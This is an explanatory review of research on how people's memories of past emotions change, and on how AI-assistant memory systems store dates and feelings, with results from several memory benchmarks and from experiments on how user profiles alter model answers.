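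Nearly all this evidence is correlational, so it can't prove that a new opinion of an event changes the remembered feeling. *Reappraising a Parent can Occur With Non-suggestive Questions* reports experiments that come closer, in which participants answered writing prompts designed to change how they judged a parent, then recalled their past emotions towards that parent. The effects on remembered happiness, interest, sadness and anger were generally smaller than earlier experiments had found for remembered love. These effects fit Levine's explanation, but a few minutes of writing evidently doesn't change remembered emotions much.

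### Unpleasant feelings usually fade faster

A person can remember that an event was awful and feel little about it now. Psychologists who study the fading affect bias look at the emotion that a memory still evokes. *Evidence for a fading affect bias in subjectively assessed affect changes* (Hoehne and Zimprich, 2025) defines the bias as the tendency for the emotion attached to negative memories to fade more strongly and more quickly than the emotion attached to positive ones. This tendency is an average, and the emotion attached to a particular memory can also stay the same, grow stronger or change from pleasant to unpleasant.

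Most researchers measure the fading in a single session. In *Thinking about negative life events as a mediator between depression and fading affect bias*, for example, participants rated how each event felt when it happened and how it felt during the session, both on a scale from −3 (extremely unpleasant) to +3 (extremely pleasant). A change from −3 to 0 means the feeling has faded by three points.

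The first rating is itself a recollection, so it may be wrong. Suppose someone felt −2 at the time but remembers it as −3. If she feels 0 now, the method measures a fade of three points when the true fade is two. People tend to overestimate both positive and negative emotions in retrospect, and *Depression history and memory bias for specific daily emotions* notes that they typically do so more for negative ones. In principle, that difference alone could produce an apparent fading affect bias where none exists.

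Diary studies avoid the problem because participants rate each event on the day it happens. *Time heals all wounds?* describes a study by Timothy Ritchie and colleagues in which people listed pleasant and unpleasant events daily, rated them, and predicted how they would feel about them in two weeks. The bias still appeared when they rated the events again two weeks later, and their predictions didn't fully account for it, so it is not just a product of faulty recall.

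*Predicting the likelihood and amount of fading, fixed, flourishing, and flexible positive and negative affect of autobiographical memories* points out, however, that two weeks is a short time, and many studies ask about much older events. According to the summary in *A Fading Affect Bias First*, diary researchers found that emotions began to fade within 12 to 24 hours, and the bias grew over intervals longer than three months. Even a note made two days after an event may therefore miss some of the original feeling.

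Low mood, anxiety and stress all tend to weaken the bias. PsyPost's *The fading affect bias impacts most memories* reports that the 2020 US presidential election was also an exception for voters on the losing side. This complicates the research on accuracy, which relies heavily on elections and referendums, because feelings about politics may not change in the way that feelings about a lost job do.

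### The mood someone is in when remembering

Mood can also influence which events come to mind. In mood-congruent memory, people more easily recall material that matches their present mood, such as sad events when they are sad. In mood-dependent memory, people more easily recall what they learned in the same mood, even if the material is neutral. For example, someone who read a recipe while sad would recall it more easily when sad again.

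These effects are hard to tell apart when people remember events from their own lives. A sad man might recall a funeral because the funeral was sad or because he was sad when he attended it. Experimenters separate the two by giving people neutral material and varying their mood both when they learn it and when they recall it.

The evidence for mood congruence is stronger. *Cognitive Behavioral Performance of Untreated Depressed Patients with Mild Depressive Symptoms* cites a meta-analysis in which patients with depression remembered more negative and less positive material than healthy volunteers did. This comparison can't isolate the effect of mood, since people with depression may also have long-standing habits of dwelling on bad news.

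Mood dependence has been much harder to reproduce. Gordon Bower reported a striking example in the late 1970s, using hypnosis to make people happy or sad, but in 1985 he and John Mayer published a failure to replicate it. Eric Eich and Janet Metcalfe later found a larger effect for words participants had come up with themselves than for words they had only read. The effect may be real under such conditions, but it isn't dependable enough to design an assistant around.

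Mood congruence matters more for a stored record. If a user is miserable in November and tries to recall how her working life has been, the bad days may come to mind first. Notes from March might correct this bias, because their wording doesn't change with her mood. But an assistant that retrieves notes by their similarity to her message may answer a gloomy message with gloomy notes, and so repeat the bias.

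### How the brain links an event to its emotion

People remember emotional events better than neutral ones, and the advantage tends to grow with time. *The slow forgetting of emotional episodic memories* (Yonelinas and Ritchey, 2015) describes an experiment in which participants rated either the complexity or the colours of each of a series of negative and neutral pictures. Five minutes later, they recognised both kinds of picture equally well. After a day, they recognised the negative pictures better than the neutral ones, but were no better at remembering which rating they had made for them.

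Yonelinas and Ritchey explain this through emotional binding. In their account, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, links an item to its context, such as the time and place. The amygdala, a neighbouring structure, links the item to the emotion it aroused, and people lose this link more slowly than the link to context. Studies of patients with brain damage support these separate roles. A week after seeing a set of slides, patients with damage to the amygdala recognised the neutral slides well but the unpleasant ones no better. Patients with damage to the hippocampus have poorer memories overall but still remember emotional material better than neutral material.

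The main rival theory is that the amygdala only helps other regions stabilise emotional memories after the event, and doesn't hold a lasting link. Yonelinas and Ritchey object that this doesn't explain why people remember the item better but not its context. Their own theory, the binding account, rests mostly on gruesome pictures and taboo words, as they acknowledge. *Examining Slowed Forgetting in Recognition Memory*, a thesis from Emory University, challenges it by reporting slower forgetting for negative pictures but not for positive ones. The benefit also extended to familiarity, the bare sense of having seen something before, which emotion shouldn't affect under the binding account.

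These experiments test whether people remember a picture, not how it made them feel, so they are compatible with Levine's results. If the binding account also holds for everyday life, a person could forget when a meeting took place but keep a strong sense that it was horrible, and the most useful part of a note might then be the date.

### Switching a memory from fear to reward in mice

*Bidirectional switch of the valence associated with a hippocampal contextual memory engram* (Redondo, Kim and colleagues, 2014) tested whether the emotional side of a memory can change while the rest stays in place. An engram is the physical trace of a memory in the brain. The researchers used male mice whose brain cells made a light-sensitive protein if they were active during a chosen period. This tagged the cells involved in one experience, so the researchers could later switch them on with blue light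 through an optical fibre. They tagged cells in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, in some mice and in the amygdala in others.

One version of the experiment went from fear to reward:

1. On day 3, each mouse received electric shocks to its feet in a chamber, and the active cells became tagged.
2. On day 5, the mouse explored a different box, where the light came on whenever it entered one end. It tended to avoid that end, although it had never received a shock there.
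3. On day 7, the light reactivated the tagged cells for 12 minutes while the mouse was with two females.
4. On day 9, the mouse explored the box with the light again.

By day 9, the 16 mice with tagged hippocampal cells had come to prefer the end with the light, while the 19 mice with tagged amygdala cells still avoided it. Reactivating the hippocampal cells on day 7 without females present didn't produce the switch, so the light alone wasn't responsible. The researchers also ran the experiment from reward to fear and got the corresponding result. Mice from the hippocampal group froze less than before when they were put back in the original shock chamber, although they hadn't been there since the shocks.

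The same hippocampal cells first made a mouse avoid a place and later made it approach one, so their activity can't always have meant "bad". Redondo and colleagues concluded that these cells represent the setting, and that the new experience changed their connections to the amygdala, where individual cells seem to serve either fear or reward. Brain tissue supported this, because after the procedure, switching on the hippocampal cells activated fewer of the amygdala cells from the first experience. To that extent, what happened and whether it felt good or bad are separable parts of a memory.

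The division between a neutral hippocampus and an emotional amygdala is probably too simple. *Hippocampal cells segregate positive and negative engrams* (Shpokayte, McKissick and colleagues, 2022) reports separate traces for good and bad experiences within the hippocampus. However, a later review, *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* (Colón, Famuyide and Eisch, 2026), still treats the dentate gyrus as able to link one setting to opposite emotional outcomes.

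The experiment can't show how people remember their feelings. It measured valence by whether a mouse approached or avoided a place, which can't distinguish relief from joy or shame from grief. It also didn't establish what the mouse remembered feeling on day 3. The procedure changed the mouse's present response to a memory, so the result is more like fading affect than like the mistakes of Perot's supporters. A person whose response changed in the same way might still know that she had once been terrified.

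### Correcting a bias or interfering with recovery

On one reading of this research, a note made at the time corrects a known bias in memory. If the user was relieved to leave her job but regrets it by November, the Perot study suggests that she will then remember less relief than she reported, so the note is better evidence of how she felt than her memory is.

This argument applies only to a note made soon after the event. If she first describes 3 March in November, the assistant will record a reconstruction, and only the record time will show that. The experiments also measured accuracy against people's own reports, so the argument supports storing reported emotion but not labels inferred by software.

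An emotion label that an assistant infers might even damage the memory the user would check it against. *Putting Emotional Memories in Context* (2026) proposes a theory predicting that the emotion concept people apply to an event alters how they later remember it. If the theory is right, a user who reads "sadness" beside the entry for 3 March may begin to remember the day as sad.

Researchers often interpret the fading affect bias as part of healthy coping, in which people draw on their mental and physical resources to limit the harm from a bad experience. On this reading, an assistant's stored note of how a user felt interferes with fading that helps the user recover.

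The most relevant evidence comes from a study of bereavement, *It was never that bad* (Safer and colleagues, 2001). People described their grief six months after the death of a spouse, then tried to recall it about four and a half years later. On average they recalled it accurately, but those whose grief had eased relatively little tended to overestimate how bad it had been. The researchers suggest that remembering one's grief as not so severe may be a sign of effective coping. Similarly, Castillo and colleagues found that people whose well-being had improved more in the pandemic showed smaller biases in recall.

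Neither study establishes causation. Exaggerating past pain might slow people's recovery, or people who have not recovered might exaggerate it to feel that they have made progress. The results also don't clearly count against keeping a note. The people who most exaggerated their past pain were doing worst, and an accurate note would show them that the early months were less terrible than they now believe. This might comfort them or take away their sense of progress.

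*A Fading Affect Bias First* cites evidence that the fading affect bias is stronger for events that people talk about with others, especially when the listener responds. Brooding alone may weaken the bias, and *Thinking about negative life events as a mediator* examines brooding as a possible link between depression and weaker fading. A reminder from an assistant could lead someone to talk about an event with others or to brood on it alone.

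The case for correction is currently stronger because researchers have measured the errors directly. The case for interference is based on correlations and a plausible account of how people cope. None of these experiments showed people their earlier ratings and then followed their recovery, though trials of technology that replays recorded feelings come closer to doing so.

The two readings also suggest different designs. If the user asks how she felt in March, the assistant can use a note from that time to correct a mistaken recollection. The note can interfere with her recovery only if she sees it, and she is most likely to see it against her wishes when the assistant raises the subject itself. Keeping the note but waiting for her to ask would preserve most of the benefit and avoid much of the risk. This matters most for people who are anxious or depressed, because their bad feelings already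 fade less.

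## Memory systems that store time and emotion, and how they score in tests

An assistant can use a note from March to correct a mistaken recollection in November only if it finds the right note and reports the feeling associated with that event. Researchers test these abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of conversations and questions for comparing memory systems.

Of two recent designs, one records when things happened but has no field for feelings, and the other tracks feelings but doesn't date them.

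### Filing a memory under the day it happened

*Beyond Dialogue Time* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes Temporal Semantic Memory, a design that files memories by when an event happens instead of when it is recorded. If a user talks on 28 May about a trip the next day, a search for 29 May should find the trip.

The system works in four steps:

1. As the user talks, a language model extracts facts, each with a subject, a relation, an object and the time at which it holds. Every fact links back to the message it came from.
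2. When a new fact arrives, the system compares it with the old ones. It can add the fact, treat it as a duplicate, update an existing fact or mark one as no longer valid.
3. About once a month, the system groups related people, places and things, and writes two kinds of summary. One covers the month's topics, and the other covers the traits and preferences that the user showed in that month.
4. When the user asks a question, software works out which period she means. It searches the summaries and the original messages by similarity, drops summaries from other periods, and moves up messages that contain facts from the right one.

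For the user who left her job, this system would link the resignation on 3 March to her message about it. It has no emotion field, but it keeps her original message searchable, including the words "cried in the car afterwards". The summary for March might still describe her as emotionally fragile about work, but that description would apply only to March, and the system would leave it out when she asked about her summer.

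Su and colleagues tested the design on LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions, each about a history of roughly 115,000 tokens (words or parts of words). With GPT-4o-mini writing the answers, the design scored 74.8%. A-MEM, a rival system that stores linked notes, scored 62.6%, and the same model scored 56.8% when given the whole history. On questions about time, the scores were 69.9%, 47.4% and 31.6%, in the same order.

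Using dates in retrieval explains only part of this lead. When the researchers switched off filtering and ranking by time, overall accuracy fell by 2 points and accuracy on the time questions by 6, but both stayed well above A-MEM's. The lead also depends on the length of the history. On LoCoMo, a benchmark with conversations of only 16,000 to 26,000 tokens, one of the two models tested did better by reading the whole conversation (74.9%) than by using the memory system (71.2%).

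### Averaging a feeling

Lu and Li (2025), in *Dynamic Affective Memory Management for Personalized LLM Agents*, describe DAM-LLM, a system whose memory entries record sentiment but no date. Each entry concerns one aspect of one thing, such as the taste of coffee, and holds positive, negative and neutral sentiment scores that add up to 1. Lu and Li call these scores a probability distribution in one place, but elsewhere they say that it isn't a standard one and that the scores represent weights of evidence. Each entry also has a short summary, a reason for the current scores and a total weight, which grows as evidence accumulates.

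Each new remark about the coffee changes the scores through a weighted average:

$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{W\,p_{\text{old}} + S\,c}{W + S}, \qquad W_{\text{new}} = W + S$$

Here $p_{\text{old}}$ is the stored set of scores, $W$ is its weight, $c$ is the set of scores for the new remark, and $S$ is the strength of that remark. (The symbols in the paper change meaning between sections, so this version follows its description in words.)

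In Lu and Li's coffee test, the entry for taste reached a positive score of 0.86 with a weight of 22.4. Suppose the user now complains about the taste, and the system gives the complaint a positive score of 0.1 and a strength of 0.8. The new positive score is:

$$\frac{22.4 \times 0.86 + 0.8 \times 0.1}{22.4 + 0.8} = \frac{19.344}{23.2} \approx 0.83$$

One complaint makes little difference, and it would take 26 like it to bring the score below a half. This is reasonable if the user likes coffee and had one bad cup, but less so if she no longer likes coffee, because the formula gives a remark from last year as much influence as an equally strong one from yesterday.

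Averaging suits attitudes that a user expresses many times, but it can misrepresent her feelings about a single event, such as a resignation. Suppose she is relieved about it in March and regrets it in November. Lu and Li report scores of (0.9, 0, 0.1) for a strongly positive remark and (0.1, 0.75, 0.15) for an ordinary negative one. If the system gives her two remarks those scores and equal strength, the average is (0.5, 0.375, 0.125). This describes mixed feelings, which she may not have had on either occasion.

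The system would then treat the entry as a problem. It measures how certain an entry is by its entropy:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

This is 0 when one sentiment has all the weight and about 1.58 when the three are equal. Lu and Li class anything above 1.4 as confused. The averaged entry scores 1.41, although neither remark exceeds the threshold on its own. The system tries to merge or improve confused entries, and it deletes those that stay confused and have little weight behind them. It could therefore delete both of her feelings about the resignation because they were different.

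So the three scores don't record the occasion of the feeling. The summary might, but the system rewrites it to fit the new scores, and the new version need not mention March. The scores also record only valence, so relief looks like joy. The same feeling can even produce both positive and negative scores, since relief at leaving a job is positive about the resignation and negative about the job.

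The benefit of updating is a smaller store. After 500 turns of conversation, the system had between 63.7% and 70.6% fewer entries than the same system without updating, and its total levelled off at about 130 to 140. A language model had generated the emotional remarks at random, so the test can't show whether the lost occasions would have mattered to anyone. In a separate test, GPT-4 rated the system's answers 4.6 out of 5 for personalisation, against 3.5 for a conventional memory system. Lu and Li note that the conventional system did better when there were only a few relevant memories, as is usual for an event that happened once.

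Xiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoMemState*, take the opposite approach. Their system stores every fact with its source and time. If a later fact replaces or contradicts an earlier one, the system keeps both and records how they are related. They warn that merging observations into a summary can lose history and hide conflicts. In the resignation example, the system would store the relief and the regret as separate entries.

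Separate entries are useful only if the assistant retrieves both. When Xiang and colleagues tested five existing systems on questions that depended on several related memories, three failed to retrieve all the relevant ones in 58% to 62% of cases. Their own system reduces this risk by following the recorded relations from each memory it finds, so the entry for March would lead to the one for November.

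### The right feeling from the wrong event

A test that checks only whether the assistant names the right emotion can miss a serious mistake. *Can Agents Relive Past Experiences?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how she felt when she won her first award. The assistant instead retrieves a memory of her passing a test. Both memories are labelled "joy", so its answer that she was happy is correct only by luck.

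The EM-TRACE framework tests event-affect binding, or recalling the right event together with the feeling that went with it. It draws its memories from GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that annotators labelled with emotions. It uses only comments with a single label from a set of 11: admiration, amusement, curiosity, joy, confusion, sadness, disappointment, surprise, excitement, desire and embarrassment.

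A language model then reduced each comment to its facts. Its instructions give the example of someone who is furious about a neighbour's loud music and can't sleep. The factual version keeps the music and the lack of sleep but drops the fury. It also drops "loud", which could count as either fact or feeling.

The resulting store held 8,030 experiences, each with its original text, a factual version and an emotion label. For 1,103 of them, another model wrote a question meant to retrieve that experience. The model was not allowed to name an emotion or copy the original wording in the question.

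For query $i$, let $E_i$ be 1 if the system retrieves the right experience and 0 otherwise. Let $A_i$ be 1 if it assigns the right emotion label and 0 otherwise. With $N$ queries, the two main measures are:

$$\text{Binding@1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E_i A_i, \qquad \text{UAR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (1 - E_i) A_i$$

Binding@1 is the share of queries for which both the event and the emotion are right. UAR, the ungrounded affect rate, is the share for which the emotion is right but the event is wrong, as in the award example. The two add up to the share of queries for which the emotion is right.

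Xie and colleagues compared five methods, with these results in percent:

| Method | Right event | Right label | Binding@1 | UAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search by facts | 71.62 | 81.32 | 71.62 | 9.70 |
| Search by emotion | 4.44 | 28.65 | 4.44 | 24.21 |
| Search by both, scores added | 72.17 | 82.41 | 72.17 | 10.24 |
| Search by both, scores multiplied | 72.08 | 82.14 | 72.08 | 10.06 |
| Search by facts, then infer the emotion again | 71.62 | 63.74 | 53.58 | 10.15 |

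Searching by emotion almost never found the right event. Many experiences share an emotion, so knowing that someone was sad does little to identify the occasion. The search wasn't good at finding the right emotion either. "Admiration" was the correct label for 272 of the 1,103 queries, so a system that always answered "admiration" would have scored 24.7%, only 4 points less than the search. The questions weren't allowed to name emotions, which probably contributed to the poor results by leaving the search with little to match. A question like "When was I most disappointed this year?" gives the system more to match, but this study doesn't test such questions.

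Adding emotion to the search by facts made almost no difference. The score rose from 71.62% to 72.17%, a difference of six queries, and the confidence intervals overlap almost completely (68.90 to 74.25 and 69.45 to 74.80). Emotion labels may have other uses, but this experiment gives little reason to store them for finding events.

Searching by facts retrieved the wrong event for 313 queries, though 107 of those events happened to have the right label. Sadness was among the worst cases, and the search missed 31 of the 85 sad experiences. In 14 of those 31 cases, it retrieved a different sad experience, so a user could get a sympathetic reply about the wrong event.

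### Keeping the label with its event

The last method in the table shows most clearly why a record should store the emotion label. Like the first method, it finds the event by its facts, but it ignores the stored label and infers the emotion again by picking whichever of 22 typical patterns, two for each emotion, is closest to the memory. It found the right event exactly as often as the first method, but binding fell from 71.62% to 53.58%.

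For 897 queries, the retrieved memory already had the right label, and the second guess changed 207 of those labels to wrong ones. For the other 206, the stored label didn't match the right answer, and the second guess changed 13 to match. Every stored label was right for its own event, so a mismatch meant the search had retrieved the wrong event. Those 13 changes weren't real corrections, because they only made the wrong memory look like the right one.

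This favours storing the emotion in the same entry as the event, so that retrieving one also retrieves the other. If an assistant stores only "User left her job" and later infers how she probably felt, it could get the emotion wrong even when it retrieves the right entry.

The size of the advantage depends on Xie and colleagues' assumption that the stored labels were correct, which wouldn't hold in a real product. Under that assumption, four of the five methods got the emotion right whenever they retrieved the right event. In a real assistant, a model would usually guess the labels during the conversation. When the second guess was based on the right event, it was correct about 75% of the time. If the original labels had been no more accurate, binding would have been about 54% either way. The study therefore supports keeping a trustworthy label with its event, but it can't show that labels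 inferred by an assistant are trustworthy.

The data also differ from an assistant's memory of one person. The comments come from many strangers, and some are brief reactions rather than experiences. The emotion labels are inferred too, though by human annotators. The memories have no dates, and no test question covers someone whose feelings towards an event have changed. The 11 emotions don't include relief, fear, anger or grief, so the test could not represent the user who was relieved to leave her job.

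Xie and colleagues also checked the answers that a model wrote from the retrieved memories. One technique changed the model's internal activity to push its writing towards the assigned emotion. A classifier detected the right emotion in 40% of these answers, compared with 29% when the model was simply given the label in words. But the answers were not better grounded in what had happened, as their average score for supporting the original text fell from 0.38 to 0.35. The emotion measure is also questionable, since an assistant can accurately tell someone that she was overjoyed without sounding overjoyed.

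### Memory systems compared with the whole history

EM-TRACE starts with a finished store. *MemEmo* also tests how systems build one from long conversations. It compares five of them (Mem0, Letta, MemOS, Mirix and MemoBase) on four tasks:

- extracting emotional information, including the type of emotion, its strength on a three-point scale and what it was about;
- updating the record when a feeling changes, without damaging entries that should stay the same;
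- answering questions about past feelings and their causes;
- detecting conflicts between new information and old, and choosing whether to overwrite the old entry, tag it or keep both.

The conversations come from simulated users. One sampled user in the medium set had about 2,030 turns over 95 sessions. The large set adds irrelevant material, which brought that user's history to about a million tokens. Each system's overall score, from 0 to 1, is the average of its four task scores. Overall scores ranged from 0.28 for Mem0 to 0.43 for Mirix on the medium set, and from 0.25 to 0.39 on the large one.

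Some of these low scores reflect what the systems are designed to store. Mem0 identified the right emotion only 14% of the time, compared with 62% for MemoBase, which builds a structured user profile. Mem0's average error for the strength of an emotion was 2.55, although two ratings on a scale from 1 to 3 can't differ by more than 2. The test presumably counted missing ratings as zeros, which would mean Mem0 often recorded no strength. This fits the Mem0-style instruction described earlier, which doesn't call for recording feelings.

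The benchmark also includes a comparison in which GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, answered without a memory system. It received either the current message alone or the whole history:

| Setting | Extraction | Updating | Questions | Conflicts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message only | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Mem0 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Letta | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
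| MemOS | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Mirix | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| MemoBase | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Whole history | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.68 |

The overall scores seem to strongly support keeping the user's words. The model did much better with the full conversations than any system did with the entries it had extracted from them. Details that a system leaves out of an entry can't be recovered from that entry later.

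Most of the gap between the whole history and the memory systems comes from detecting conflicts, where the whole history scored 0.91 and no memory system exceeded 0.28. Without that task, the average is 0.60 for the whole history and 0.54 for MemoBase. On extraction, the two best systems scored about the same as the whole history.

On questions about past feelings, which are closest to what a user would ask, the model scored 0.58 when given the whole history. This was lower than the scores of all five systems and only slightly higher than its score with no history (0.54). Given only the correct evidence for each question, it scored 0.79. So the model could use the right passage when it had it, but often failed to find it in a very long conversation.

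### Simulated feelings and model judges

The high score without any history suggests that a model can guess the answers to many of the questions. The benchmark uses fixed rules to connect events to emotions, which may explain this. A promotion brings pride and joy, and a break-up brings anger or despair, so a system that assumes the usual reaction will often be right about these simulated users. It would be wrong about someone who cries with relief after resigning, and a record of the feeling is most useful in cases like that.

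Ten annotators reviewed a third of the data, and five specialists then audited the result. The specialists' agreement with the automatic labels was above 90% for facts but only above 75% for fine-grained sentiment. Since the specialists may have disagreed with up to a quarter of the sentiment labels, a memory system can't reasonably be expected to match all of them.

GPT-4o-mini also graded the answers. Its scores correlated fairly well with those of human judges, at about 0.79, but the two differed on conflict detection, the task that matters most to the comparison. Human judges gave the five systems between 0.41 and 0.47 on this task, while GPT-4o-mini gave them between 0.06 and 0.28. The benchmark reports human scores only for the memory systems, so the true size of their disadvantage on this task is unclear. Human judges also gave Mirix and MemoBase overall scores of 0.457 and 0.455,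 slightly above the 45% that *MemEmo* gives as the limit for all five.

*ES-MemEval* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests memory in long-term emotional support, using 18 simulated users, 401 conversations and 1,209 questions. Its weakness is that, in part of the test, GPT-4o played the user, wrote some of the assistant's replies and graded all of them. Whenever it had access to past conversations, it gave its own replies a perfect 5 for memory, personalisation and emotional support. The comparisons between ways of retrieving text are more informative because the same judge grades the same model under different conditions.

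### Keeping the user's words and searching them

One of the simulated users in *ES-MemEval* feels overwhelmed by her sister's engagement. Her reaction makes sense only to someone who remembers that she went through a break-up months earlier. A label such as "overwhelmed" beside "sister's engagement" would be accurate but would leave out the break-up that explains the feeling.

Chen and colleagues tried retrieving single turns, short exchanges and whole conversations. The open model Mistral-24B answered best with whole conversations, scoring 1.27 out of 2, against 1.20 for exchanges and 1.15 for single turns. They conclude that the relevant information is scattered and becomes meaningful only when several turns are combined. But the difference may be partly due to the amount of text, since the four conversations in the best setting contained about three times as much as the 30 turns.

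The same model scored 1.01 when it read a user's entire history. GPT-4o also did slightly better with retrieved conversations (1.33) than without retrieval (1.25). These results agree with the question-answering scores in *MemEmo* and with LongMemEval, where reading everything was worse than Temporal Semantic Memory. The evidence therefore favours storing the user's words and searching them over making the model read all of them each time. However, most of these tests used models well behind the current ones, and stronger models may cope better with long histories.

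Some questions in *ES-MemEval* have no answer in the conversation history, and the assistant should say so. Adding retrieved conversations lowered GPT-4o's score on these questions from 1.67 to 1.30. Chen and colleagues suggest that the extra material encouraged overconfident answers. Similarly, an assistant that finds a conversation about the resignation may tell the user how she felt, even if she never said.

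Extracted entries are still useful because they are shorter and easier to correct, and a system can keep them alongside the original words. *MemMachine* (2026) treats the raw conversation as the authority on what a user said or decided. *QUMem* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that extracts facts, preferences and broader insights, and links each one to the messages that support it. For instance, if a user joined a swimming club and wanted a supportive class, the system might infer that she prefers low-pressure exercise.

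Such links would be valuable in an emotional profile because they would let the user or the developer discover a bad inference, although they couldn't prevent one. If the assistant stored "User is emotionally fragile about work", anyone could follow the link and see that the claim was based only on remarks from a single afternoon. DAM-LLM's averaged scores can't be checked this way because they don't identify the remarks behind them.

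### Choosing a memory when the user hasn't asked for one

In most of these tests, someone asks about the past. But a person who is upset may just describe her day, and the assistant has to decide whether a stored memory would help. *ENPMR-Bench* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,872 short emotional-support dialogues in Chinese and a store of 11,846 memories. Each dialogue has one correct memory, which the researchers chose according to what the user seems to need. For example, a lonely user needs a memory about a relationship, and a user with low confidence may need one about a past success.

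The usual similarity search did badly. The best of four embedding models ranked the correct memory first in fewer than 10% of cases and among the top ten in about 46%. A message about feeling isolated resembles other such messages, so the search tends to retrieve those, but repeating them may not comfort the user.

Choosing the right memory moderately improved the replies. With GPT-4o as the judge, the model DeepSeek-V3 scored at most 4.38 out of 5 for empathy when it used memories from similarity search, and 4.91 when it was given the correct memory. Human judges compared DeepSeek-V3's replies when it chose a memory from a shortlist with its replies when it was given the correct one, and also scored the latter higher (4.63 against 4.23).

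In one dialogue, a photographer felt that nobody understood his environmental work. One reply praised his talent, while the reply based on the correct memory suggested talking to a professor who appreciates that kind of work. The assistant needed a record of someone who might understand him, not of how he had felt in the past.

These results depend on the researchers' theory of what people need, which they adapted from Maslow's hierarchy of needs, a classification of human motives. They acknowledge that their rules may not cover how people use memories in real emotional support. Each dialogue was also built around one memory, so a different memory might help just as much and still be marked wrong.

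Other designers have proposed using the strength of an emotion to decide which memories come up. *Not Forgotten* (2026), which describes a memory for a robot head called Kim, includes this term in its ranking:

$$M_{\text{emotion}} = 1 + 0.5\sqrt{v^2 + a^2}$$

$v$ is valence and $a$ is arousal, or how intense the feeling is. A neutral memory gets 1. If both $v$ and $a$ can reach 1 in size, the most emotional memories get about 1.7. Because the formula squares the valence, an unpleasant memory gets the same advantage as an equally intense pleasant one.

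This resembles how people remember emotional events better than neutral ones, but without the usual fading, so the system would keep favouring the memory of an upsetting day even after the user had stopped minding. The experiments with Kim used preferences loaded in advance, so they don't show how people react when a system favours their most emotional memories. *ENPMR-Bench* gives some reason to doubt that approach, since the memory that helped the photographer was useful because of who was in it.

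## Experiments on how a stored profile changes an assistant's answers

A record that an assistant retrieves should affect its answer only when the record is relevant to the question. A note that a user lost her job may help with a question about savings, but it shouldn't affect the answer to a question about a friend's birthday. Researchers test this by asking a model the same question with and without stored information about the user. If the question has nothing to do with the user, the answer shouldn't change.

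### Social position and emotional understanding

Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, gave 15 models a standard test of emotional understanding. For each short scenario, the model has to choose what the person described most likely feels. In one, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will get a promotion, and the correct answer is joy, chosen from pride, relief, joy, hope and guilt. Kevin isn't the user, so the answer shouldn't depend on who the user is.

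The researchers tested each model with no profile, with profiles of advantaged users and with profiles of disadvantaged users. They wrote an advantaged and a disadvantaged version of 30 short descriptions of people. For example, the advantaged historian holds a chair at an Ivy League university, inherited money and collects antique maps, while the disadvantaged one teaches at three community colleges and sells plasma to pay for library loans. Annotators checked the 42 scenarios for any where the answer might reasonably depend on a person's background, and the researchers removed 9, leaving 33.

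These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Model | No profile | Advantaged | Disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.91 | 80.10 | 77.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.85 | 81.62 | 76.57 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.70 | 68.99 | 68.18 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.85 | 64.91 | 62.24 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.64 | 58.69 | 65.56 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.64 | 69.92 | 69.49 |

In 11 of the 15 models, both kinds of profile changed the score by a statistically significant amount. Ten of those models got worse, and GPT-OSS 20B improved.

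The test has only 33 questions, so each is worth about 3 percentage points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell substantially, from 30 correct answers to an average of between 25 and 27. But some of the statistically significant changes are tiny. The smallest Microsoft model, for example, lost about a sixth of one correct answer on average.

The two kinds of profile also differed less in their effect than the paper's emphasis on inequality might suggest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 10.8 points with an advantaged profile and only another 2.7 with a disadvantaged one. Social position mattered more for DeepSeek-R1, which lost 3.2 points with an advantaged profile and another 5.1 with a disadvantaged one. Qwen2.5 7B did better with disadvantaged profiles.

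Some of the loss may come from irrelevant text in the context. In a side experiment, the researchers put unrelated past conversations before each question. Claude 3.5 Haiku's score fell from 69.05% to 43.57%, and GPT-OSS 20B's from 63.64% to 44.04%, far larger drops than any profile caused in these two models. But irrelevant text doesn't easily explain the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged profiles, because differences in the profiles' length, readability and tone didn't account for it.

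Fang and colleagues sorted the models' errors by type, based on the models' written reasoning. They attributed 93% of DeepSeek-R1's errors with advantaged profiles, and 71% with disadvantaged ones, to distraction by details of the profile. For GPT-OSS 20B, the figure was below 4% with both kinds of profile. A profile does little harm to a model that mostly ignores it, but this doesn't explain why GPT-OSS improved.

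A second experiment used 81 simpler profiles, covering every combination of three age groups, three genders, three religions and three races. The regression tables compare each group with white Christian men aged 35 to 64. (A caption describes the baseline as non-religious and aged 25 to 34, but the tables list separate effects for those groups, so they can't be the baseline.) When the user was Muslim, Mistral Large V2 scored about 6 percentage points lower, while a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 scored about 3 points higher, though the second result was borderline. Because the direction of the effect varied between models, the experiment doesn't show that any one group always gets worse treatment.

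### Advice, and a retraining remedy

The same researchers also tested the model's advice. They rewrote scenarios from a test of emotion management in the first person, so that a question about Alex's nerves before a presentation became a request from the user. The model chose among four reactions that experts had ranked.

Without extended reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave worse advice to women (coefficient −0.102) and non-binary people (−0.041) than to men. With extended reasoning, the coefficient for women shrank to −0.036. The paper describes the outcome both as right or wrong and as a score from 1 to 4, so it's unclear whether −0.102 means a drop of about ten percentage points or a tenth of a point. Qwen3 4B, when it used extended reasoning, did better for women and non-binary people than for men.

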